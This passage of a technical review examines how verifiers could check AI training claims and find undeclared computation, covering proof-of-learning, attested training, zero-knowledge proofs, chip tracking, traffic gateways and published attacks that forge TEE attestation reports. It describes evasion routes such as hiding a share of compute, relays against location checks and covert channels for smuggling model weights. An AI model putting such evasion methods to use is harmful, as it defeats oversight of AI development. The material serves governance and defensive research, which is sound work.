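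This goal requires a transcript to be both faithful and unique. A transcript is faithful if training on the stated data leads from each checkpoint to the next. It is unique if the developer could not have found a different dataset that produces the same final weights. Repeating segments of the training tests only faithfulness. In an extreme case, a developer could declare M's finished weights to be the random starting point, and no segment would fail. Choi and colleagues address uniqueness by making the developer commit in advance to the seed for the starting weights and to the order of the data, which removes the choices that the forgers exploited.

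For faithfulness, they found a test that takes little enough computation to apply to every segment. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen. The verifier measures this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts badly. It takes the average loss on unseen documents and subtracts the loss on a document from the segment. In experiments with GPT-2 and two Pythia models, this score was on average highest at the checkpoint directly after the segment that contained the document, and then declined. An invented checkpoint would not show this pattern, which was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

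The verifier can use the same effect to set an upper limit on how much of a segment the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much each document's score rose over the segment and finds the value below which 10% of unseen documents fall. Skipped documents behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that value, but few documents that the model trained on should. If 4% of the segment's documents fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the segment. If only 0.5% do, the limit is 5%.

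Choi and colleagues report that their tests caught every known attack on proof-of-learning and required as little as 1.3% of the original training computation. They do not claim the tests are provably secure, and new attacks may get past them. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem.

### Attested training

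With hardware attestation, a trusted program can do the training and sign a record of its inputs and outputs. Nobody then has to repeat the training to check it, so differences in rounding do not matter. However, the verifier has to trust the hardware and the program.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an early prototype called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module to record hashes of the software a cloud machine loads, then of the training code, the data and the resulting weights. It works with ordinary GPUs, but unlike a TEE, a Trusted Platform Module does not isolate the running program. The prototype covered only fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) on publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet suggest that a verifier could use the record to confirm that training introduced no backdoor, but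 they also say the project does not yet detect poisoned data. Someone still has to inspect the data, because a hash only identifies them.

Developers commonly publish "model cards" that describe a model's training and performance, but readers have to take them on trust. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built on Intel's Software Guard Extensions, that produces signed entries for these cards. One program trains the model inside a TEE and signs the hashes of the data, the settings and the finished weights. Other programs measure the make-up of a dataset, the model's accuracy and fairness, or a single answer.

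A verifier can join these entries through the hashes they share. Suppose one entry records that the dataset with hash 51fa… is 48% female, and another records that a program trained model 9b1e… on dataset 51fa…. Together they show that the model was trained on a dataset that is 48% female, without revealing the data. The verifier also keeps a list of which program may make which claim, so the program that measures accuracy cannot sign a statement about training. Laminator hashes each file while reading it into protected memory, so an operator cannot swap the file between hashing and use.

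Duddu and colleagues tested the prototype on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The models had between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and ran on an ordinary processor. The researchers expected the added time to consist of a roughly constant time for signing, plus hashing time that grows with file size. Their baseline program already ran inside a TEE, so the comparison leaves out the slowdown from the TEE itself, which Asad and Grunseid put at about 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs.

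### A small TEE that checks untrusted GPUs

Many data centres still use GPUs that have no TEE, and training entirely inside a processor's TEE is slow. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use an unprotected GPU for the heavy computation while a processor's TEE checks random samples of it.

The aim is to certify that a model was trained with differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about any one person in its data. At each training step, the method caps the influence of every example and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it.

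The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights. At each step the GPU calculates the proposed change to the weights, caps each example's influence and submits the result. The TEE then decides at random, with a probability of 10%, whether to repeat the calculation. The TEE adds the noise itself, updates the weights and gives the GPU the seed for the noise so the GPU can update its own copy. Because the GPU has to submit its result first, it cannot adjust the result to cancel the noise or follow the procedure only on the steps that the TEE checks. The checks run while training continues, and the TEE signs a certificate only if all of them succeed.

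If the TEE checks each step with probability p and the developer falsifies M steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. When p is 10%, that chance is 99.5% for 50 false steps but only 10% for a single one.

Rounding is a problem here too, because the GPU's results never exactly match the processor's. Ge and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance would let a cheater push the weights slightly in the same direction at every step while staying below the limit. Their TEE therefore adds up the small differences and stops the run if the total grows too large. When a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision before judging it. For the language models, the total tampering that could go undetected was equivalent to about five to ten fully falsified steps, with 95% confidence.

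In tests on one GPU, the scheme made private training of four small language models take 4.4% to 14.9% longer. Checking 15% of steps raised the maximum increase to 30.2%, because the processor could no longer keep up. Ge and colleagues extrapolated from five steps that training entirely inside the TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. The tests only fine-tuned the models, the largest of which had a few hundred million parameters. Repeating even a few steps of a frontier training run would be difficult on a processor.

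The researchers treat fewer than 50 false steps as tolerable because their simulated attacks gained little from that many. On five of six tasks, 50 false steps improved the model by less than one point, and on the sixth by about 2.3 points. The simulated attacks were meant to make the model more accurate, and a developer with another aim might need fewer steps. In the paper's worst-case calculation, a few false steps aimed at one person's record could weaken that person's privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds. The threshold of 50 therefore should not be applied to other claims, such as the absence of a backdoor, without new experiments.

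### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust either the chip maker or a verifier with access to the data, but the computation required is an obstacle. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that took 72 seconds to train a logistic regression, a very simple statistical model, for one pass over about 262,000 records and prove that it had done so. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of such proofs at more than 1,000 times for some models with 10 million parameters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times for training at the largest scale.

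Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could bring the developer's overhead down to between 2% and 10%. It would prove random samples of the run instead of all of it, in these steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers a private description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
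2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Devices on the cables between machines separately hash the data that pass through, so the developer cannot invent a computation that never took place.
3. After training, the auditor signs the end of this record and reveals the random number, which determines what to check.
4. The developer repeats the selected calculations and produces a proof that they match the earlier hashes. The auditor sees neither the weights nor the data.

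The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, including the rounding, so the design needs training to be exactly repeatable. Sable and FlashProve differ in that their proofs cover a whole-number version of a model.

Only a small part of the proposal is based on measurements. All the figures below except the first are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million.

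| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% more training time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for software that does not yet exist |
| Proof of one full training step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| A mixed set of checks over the run | About $326,000 | Estimated |
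| Time to a usable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The audit's sampling is weaker across steps than within one set of results. Within a set, the auditor would check 4,605 randomly chosen numbers. If 1% of the numbers in the set were wrong, the chance of missing the fraud would be about 1 in 10²⁰. If 1% of the steps were false and the auditor checked 1,000 steps, it would miss all the false ones about 4 times in 100,000. If only one step out of 100,000 were false, the same check would miss it 99% of the time.

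Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million at the estimated rate, or 14% of the budget. The $326,000 set contains only ten full-step proofs, with thousands of smaller checks on parts of other steps, so the strongest detection figure does not apply to it. The researchers argue that a narrow claim, such as a limit on total computation, would need far fewer checks and cost perhaps $15,000 to $25,000.

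The design depends on a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to change each weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no such proof for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. They set a model with 1 million parameters as the first target and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The missing proof is one of 13 open problems they list.

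Another limitation is that the design covers only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for models that use all their weights on every token. Many leading models use only some of their weights for each token. Developers also train them further with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own scored attempts. Because the model produces this data during training, a transcript would have to include the seeds behind each attempt and the scoring method. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave both extensions to future work.

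### What a verified transcript says about the data

If M's transcript passes every check, the verifier has good evidence that the developer trained M largely on the dataset it committed to. This evidence applies to the model people use if the transcript's final hash is 9b1e…, the hash of the tested and deployed weights.

The transcript does not show where the data came from. The developer could fill D with text from another model, commit to it and train on it honestly. Laminator lets a verifier combine the training record with a third party's certificate of the dataset's origin. The certificate must contain the same hash, 51fa…, and is only as reliable as its issuer's knowledge of who made the data.

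Showing that the developer used nothing else is harder. Random checks within the declared run can reveal large additions but usually miss very small ones. If the developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it committed to, half of the steps use documents that are not in D, so each check has an even chance of exposing the fraud, and seven checks catch it with 99% probability. If the developer adds only 10%, reaching that probability takes 49 checks. If 1,000 documents out of a billion are secret, a check of 1,000 randomly chosen documents has about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

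A developer could also train M on forbidden data before the declared run, then present the result as the starting weights. A verifier can rule this out by generating the starting weights from the committed seed and comparing them with the ones the developer presented. Choi and colleagues build their method around such a commitment. The basic zero-knowledge design fixes the starting weights but does not prove that they were random, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this proof as a possible upgrade. For a fine-tuned model, the starting weights are an earlier model, which needs its own transcript. A verifier cannot use any transcript to detect a separate training run that the developer never declared.

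A verifier can also test the contents of D without reading all of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving that a public classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, flags less than a stated share of the data. Suppose it flags 3% of 10,000 randomly chosen documents. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the chance that the share in all of D differs from this by more than two percentage points is at most 2 × exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²), or about 0.07%. The true share of flagged documents is almost certainly between 1% and 5%. This limit doesn't account for the classifier's own mistakes. If the classifier is a model from M's lineage, it may miss the same harmful text that M would.

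A verifier with a complete transcript and a clean classifier result can still miss another model's influence, as with the number sequences in the subliminal learning experiment. To detect it, the verifier would need to know that a model had written the numbers, and which model.

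## Finding computation that was not declared

An attestation report or training transcript is evidence only about the work it describes. Suppose the developer declares that a data centre only serves M, and every server there returns a valid report containing the hash of M's weights. The developer could still be training a second, undeclared model on the same machines or in another building.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how one machine can run monitored and unmonitored models at the same time. The hypervisor that starts the attested virtual machine can also start a second one that runs a different model without monitoring. The processor isolates the two, so the attested software cannot detect the second virtual machine, and the attested machine's report remains correct. Requiring a report from every chip would not reveal the second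 virtual machine, because a report shows which software a virtual machine loaded but not how much of the chip's time that software used.

Leaving even a small share of a data centre's work undeclared can hide a large amount of computation. In an example from Gloria Z, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10¹⁹ in total. If the developer leaves 1% out of its declarations, the hidden work runs at 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, it reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Real workloads rarely reach a chip's top speed, and at 40% of it the hidden run would take about 289 days. The European Union's AI Act uses a higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations, to identify models that may pose systemic risk. To reach that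 in 116 days at top speed, the developer would have to hide 10% of the data centre's work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the search for undeclared work into two tasks, accounting for all use of known data centres and checking that nobody has a hidden one. A cheat will choose whichever gap the verifier is less likely to notice, so a strict check on known data centres cannot make up for a weak search for hidden ones. A cheat could also combine a small violation of each kind, so the paper suggests halving the limit for each task. The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. The hidden work in the example equals the output of 100 chips, so a system built to this standard might miss it.

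### Counting and locating chips

A chip register gives every advanced AI chip an identity at the factory and records each transfer until the chip is destroyed. Few factories can make such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports fewer than two dozen plants making chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

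Inspectors can check the register by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to detect any removals. This requires no new technology, but the host country has to let the inspectors in. Chips sold before the register began may be hard to find, and later entries can be wrong if the named buyer is a front for someone else. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC through front companies. A factory register would have listed those chips under the front companies' names.

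A remote location check can show whether a chip is still at its registered location. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the chip is at most ½ × 0.00079 × 200,000 = 79 km away. This distance defines a circle around the server, and with several servers, the chip must be inside all of their circles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

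Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to locate rented GPUs using public measurement stations. They traced an NVIDIA B200 to within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named, and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. An older V100 had fewer stations nearby, and the uncertainty grew to 270 km. In a cruder test with 30 reference points, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the method could not tell Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s.

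Replies cannot travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that something is nearby. The operator can delay a reply, so a slow one proves little. The operator of a smuggled chip could install a relay at the approved site to answer for the chip. If the chip has to sign each reply with its own secret key, the relay must forward the challenge to the real chip, and the extra distance delays the reply. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of that key as the main danger, since a thief could sign replies from anywhere.

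Alpay and Alpay identify a GPU without a key, using small differences in how quickly its parts reach memory, and argue that a relay could not imitate this pattern. Their method distinguished two GPUs of different models every time, but they rely on earlier research for GPUs of the same model. Their stations timed replies from the server's network port, not the GPU, which seems to allow a relay. An operator can also refuse to run the test. Even a perfect location check would not reveal what the chip was computing.

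### Recording all traffic in and out

A data centre has far fewer outside connections than chips, so a verifier could monitor the connections instead. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway through which all traffic must pass. It works as follows:

1. The gateway hashes the contents of everything that enters or leaves and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
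2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility and identify the declared work that produced them.
3. The facility repeats that work and compares the results. Missing data, or output that no declared work explains, is grounds for an investigation.

The operator could still train a secret model inside the data centre, but would have to send the model's weights or answers through the gateway to use it elsewhere.

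Neither side has to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The operator recalculates the hashes and confirms that no secrets leave with them. The gateway overwrites some of the technical labels on each data packet with random numbers to block messages hidden there. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither controls the result. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that an operator can't send a message by varying the gaps between them.

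The hardware would consist mainly of programmable chips, network parts and splitters that are already on sale. So far, Cankaya and colleagues have run only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built a device that cleans packet labels at that speed, but it relies on a single trusted party to control it.

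The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. If the facility cannot repeat an answer exactly, it has to accept small differences, and the operator can use them to encode about 0.1 bits per token. At 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. This is a worst case in which the GPUs are fully busy and the operator controls every answer. Making the computation exactly repeatable would largely close the leak.

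Faked hardware failures leak much less. A cluster of that size would normally have about 96 failures a day, and the point at which each one cuts off an answer can encode about 13 bits, for a total of roughly 1,250 bits a day. That is far too little to leak a model's weights but enough for a short message, such as the conclusion of a secret analysis. The design also assumes that guards and sensors rule out hidden cables, radio links and signals sent through the power lines.

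### Power and network readings

Data centres already have power meters, and large training runs draw steady power for weeks. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew a constant load of about 150 kW. Verifiers could estimate a site's total computation from its meter readings, subtract the declared work and investigate the difference.

Readings can also help distinguish training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and processor use. The operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone. The paper found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and a climate simulation can draw steady power, as training does.

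To find the missing 1% in the example, a verifier would need to predict the power use of the declared work to within less than 1%. An operator could make this harder by declaring inefficient programs, running better ones and using the time saved for secret work. The verifier would then need to work out how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open problem. Power readings are therefore better for finding a large undeclared run than a small one.

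Language models could help interpret the readings. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a demonstration in which a Claude model read power, memory and temperature data and judged whether a machine was training a model or running one. If the machines belonged to Anthropic, Claude's judgment would no longer be outside evidence, because Claude would be checking models from its own lineage.

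### Timed challenges

A verifier can also test whether a chip is free by giving it a task and timing the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed four such tasks for GPUs that contain no trusted hardware:

- searching for an input whose hash falls below a target, which occupies many processor cores and much of the memory
- multiplying large matrices, which occupies the circuits that AI models use most
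- a long chain of calculations that each depend on the one before, so the operator cannot split them among several chips
- hashing data in the GPU's own memory, which takes longer if the data are really somewhere else

Each task includes a new random number, so the operator cannot prepare the answer. If the average reply over many rounds is too slow, the chip was probably busy with something else. In the experiments, competing work and the location of the data measurably changed the timing. Monfared and colleagues describe these timing changes as rough indicators of use, not proofs.

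The method suits chips that the operator has declared idle. On a busy chip, the challenges compete with legitimate work and use considerable power. The chip can run any computation between challenges, and a hidden GPU of the same type might answer in its place.

Memory challenges test what a machine is storing. The verifier fills all of the machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of random positions within a deadline. If the operator has deleted 1% of the data to make room for a secret model, the verifier can detect this with 95% probability by checking 299 positions, by the same calculation as for false training segments. If the operator keeps the deleted data elsewhere, retrieving it would take longer. Cankaya cites 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a read from a server's own memory, 1,000 to 2,000 for a request to another server, and 3,000 or more for a fast solid-state disk.

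These differences are so small that the timing device has to be very close to the server. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, during which normal work stops. The test would erase a secret model held in the memory it fills, but the operator could restore the model from any storage the verifier had missed.

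Gloria Z suggests a version for machines in use, in which the verifier requests a quick calculation that needs M's weights. A GPU that did not hold them could not reply in time. This would expose an operator that had replaced M with another model, but it would not expose one that also ran a small second model in the memory M left free.

### Chips with built-in limits

Chips could instead count their own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip each hold an allowance that falls with use. When the allowance runs out, the block disables part of the chip until an authority signs a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design, called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), puts a separate processor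 next to the AI chip to monitor its instructions and data. An enclosure around both wipes the secret keys if someone tries to open it.

Neither design has a working prototype. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults. Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the server can reset or forge them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that proper metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Until then, someone hiding computation could use older chips that lack metering.

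A simpler approach is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. This works because answering users takes much less bandwidth than ordinary training. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 200 bytes with its packaging, the group needs about 51 megabytes a second to answer users. In ordinary training, groups of chips have to exchange updates for every weight at every step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one exchange at two bytes per weight is 810 gigabytes, which would take about 4.4 hours at that rate.

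Inspectors could enforce this limit on existing chips by controlling the cables, without seeing any code. The limit would not stop every run in the example, because 128 chips alone, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days. Newer training methods also exchange data much less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

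### Whether existing chips are enough

Three designs combine these methods into larger systems for checking agreements between states.

| Design | Evidence it relies on | Use of existing chips | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Six layers: chip security features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies | Taps and sensors can be added, but insecure chips may need replacing for the first layer | Staff-based layers soonest; a cheat could probably get round the others until research advances |
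| Scher and Thiergart | A catalogue of methods, from inspections to secure processors | Inspections and bandwidth limits work now; the chips' TEEs may be too weak against a state | Inspections immediately; one form of FlexHEG within two years of work; most others need years |
| Cankaya | Network taps and random checks in a sealed facility, with optional memory challenges | Sufficient, if both sides can guard and inspect the site | Most parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole system |

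*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, each meant to detect violations without the others. A state that forged its chips' reports would still have to hide its power use from the meters and keep its engineers quiet. The layers that depend on people need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are to the state.

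Cankaya, who works at MIRI, advises researchers to stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. An attacker at the factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope may not reveal the change. In three decades of trying, nuclear arms control researchers have made only very simple electronics that both sides could trust. His system therefore gives the verifier, the operator and a third party a computer each. The three computers repeat the same sample of work inside a sealed room, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match.

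Gloria Z, who wrote her essay during a MIRI fellowship, is more hopeful about chips. She argues that people could come to trust publicly available chip designs as they trust open-source software, and notes that companies already use some open security chips in commercial products. She accepts that manufacturing remains hard to inspect, so a published design does not guarantee that the finished chip matches it.

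Cankaya aims for a system that governments could install in weeks or months, but its gateway, memory probes and secure facility all need further engineering and testing against attack. The system also relies on control of the building instead of trust in the chips, so it requires guards, cameras, radio sensors and surprise inspections. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The designs therefore differ less on whether existing chips can be used than they first appear to. A state could keep the chips it has if it admits inspectors. Otherwise it would need new chips, which may take most of a decade to spread.

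### Building on commercial privacy products

The private AI services of Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use some of the necessary technology. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could check the attestation report of every server a company runs, just as a user's phone does before it sends a message. The attested software could also be required to pass each request through a safety filter and publicly log a summary of the computing it used. The auditor would know these rules were in force without reading anyone's conversations.

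The strongest argument for this approach is that customers will pay for privacy, which gives companies their own reason to fix faulty measurements, publish their software and extend protection to large groups of GPUs. Regulators could build on that work instead of persuading companies to install a separate and costly system. This would also weaken the claim that safety requires mass surveillance.

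The strongest objection is that these products protect against a dishonest cloud company, and a state is much harder to defend against. A cloud company may want to cut costs or look at customers' data, but it usually does not control the chip maker. A state can open its own machines and attack the chips directly. It might also obtain the chip maker's signing keys, by pressure or theft, and produce validly signed reports for software that never ran. Gloria Z, who favours building on these products, concedes that a company gains little by making them withstand a state.

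Commercial demand for privacy also does little to help detect undeclared work. A customer who wants private answers needs to know that the attested program handled them properly, and has no reason to care what else the machine was doing. Privacy products are therefore a good basis for a regulator checking a company's declared services. An agreement between rival states would also need inspections, network taps or other evidence that does not depend on the chip maker.

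### What companies and states might accept

Cost and secrecy will largely decide whether companies cooperate. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It must also not make the data centre less secure, so only hashes leave his system by default. Companies could also gain from verification. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could allow more sales.

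States need some assurance that their rivals will keep to the same limits. Cankaya and colleagues quote a May 2025 interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Openness between rivals has some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

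Imperfect verification can still deter a state that wants to avoid being caught. If exposure would hurt the state ten times as much as cheating could help it, cheating would leave it worse off on average whenever the chance of detection is above 10%. Deterrence works only if the parties can tell cheating from accidents. A failed hash might come from a faulty chip, and a state that expects its rival to accept that excuse has less to fear. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations. Countries would find remote off-switches harder to accept, because whoever controlled the switches could shut down another country's computers. Some proposals would require several governments to approve each shutdown.

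US legislation has focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act and two other bills on chips and chip-making equipment. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, and the final text was expected in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

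The act would allow several kinds of checks, including inspections, signals that reveal a chip's location, and "attestations", which here are statements by companies, not signed reports from hardware. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. A company that knew the date could bring smuggled chips back before inspectors counted them.

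The industry disagrees about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him the company could do the checks. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

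Opponents also fear that the checks would weaken the chips' security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit any location feature. Supporters reply that the act requires nothing that would restrict how a chip works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area.

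That clause also means the act would not require the built-in limits described above. Its checks could reveal that a chip had left its approved site, but not that 1% of a data centre was training a secret model. The requirement applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would give other governments no evidence about computation inside the United States.

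## How attestations can be false, and the defences

A valid signature on an attestation report shows that someone used the right key. To conclude that a genuine chip measured the software correctly, the verifier also has to consider who could have tampered with the chip and what they would gain.

### A different adversary

Chip makers designed TEEs for cloud customers mainly to stop hostile software, such as a hypervisor controlled by an intruder. They rely largely on the cloud company's guards to prevent physical attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. The post treats this security as reasonable to rely on for most purposes.

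A developer that runs M in its own data centre doesn't have to get past physical security, because it owns the servers, employs the technicians and may have the chips to itself for months before a verifier arrives. Gloria Z therefore counts physical attacks, and even secret help from the chip maker, as realistic threats when states check each other's compliance with a treaty.

A developer that wants a false report about M can attack any genuine chip of the right type, because a standard report does not show where the chip is or who controls it. Someone who wants a hospital's records, by contrast, must break into the machine that holds them.

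### Published failures

An attestation report can mislead if someone stole the signing key, the chip recorded a false measurement, the report came from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection, or the chip maker cheated.

Two results from autumn 2025 concern signing keys. WireTap let researchers with physical access to a server with older memory forge reports from Intel chips in under 45 minutes, using less than $1,000 of equipment. TEE.fail, published in October, did the same on newer Intel servers in about 15 minutes at a similar cost. Skyfall (November 2026) let anyone who controlled an AMD server's hypervisor read secrets inside a protected virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

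Other attacks falsify the measurement without compromising the key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used brief physical access, control of the server's software and $159 of parts to obtain valid Intel reports with false measurements. It also undermined protected virtual machines on AMD servers. Fabricked, which dates to April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*), let a malicious host read protected memory and forge reports on AMD servers without physical access. Mior, made public in autumn 2026, let an attacker who controlled both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware do the same. A measurement can also be accurate but incomplete, as in the WhatsApp audit.

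The link between an attestation report and a connection can fail even if the hardware works correctly. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) say in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that an attacker who has obtained a server's connection key can make a client accept a report from a different machine, without needing physical access.

A dishonest chip maker could fake reports without any of these attacks. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any software without having the chip. A government might also pressure the maker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone. Its author thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep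 key material that such a letter could reach, but calls this speculative. The letters normally cover customer records, so the government would probably need a different legal route to demand signing keys.

### What the makers fixed

Intel and AMD have generally fixed flaws that software alone can exploit and declined to fix those that require physical access.

| Result | Physical access | Response |
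|---|---|---|
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Needed | Both makers call such attacks out of scope |
| DDRop | Needed briefly | The researchers informed both makers before publication |
| Fabricked | Not needed | AMD released fixes for server processors in November and December 2025 |
| Skyfall | Not needed | AMD lists a processor update dated 12 August 2026 and planned the remaining firmware for November |
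| Mior | Not needed | AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned the remaining firmware for December |
| Redirected connections | Not needed | Some suppliers changed their products; others had not by September 2026 |

AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. Intel also keeps its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to guard against physical access, since they promise to keep data safe from the company that runs the machine.

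AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the chip's security processor. AMD considers the flaw outside its threat model but still released updates as an extra precaution.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple, suggests a more modest goal for it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes her view that it exists to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She adds that a cloud company has no business reason to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could ruin the company. Her argument is more reassuring to a cloud customer than to a verifier of M, because a developer may have much to gain from one false report.

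### Guarded machines and proof of custody

Guards keep attackers away from the keys and the memory, but the verifier also needs to know that the chip that signed the report is inside the guarded building. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a certificate for this. The organisation that guards the building reads each chip's unique identity number from documents the maker has signed, then puts the number in a certificate signed with the organisation's own key. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the chip's number with the one in the certificate.

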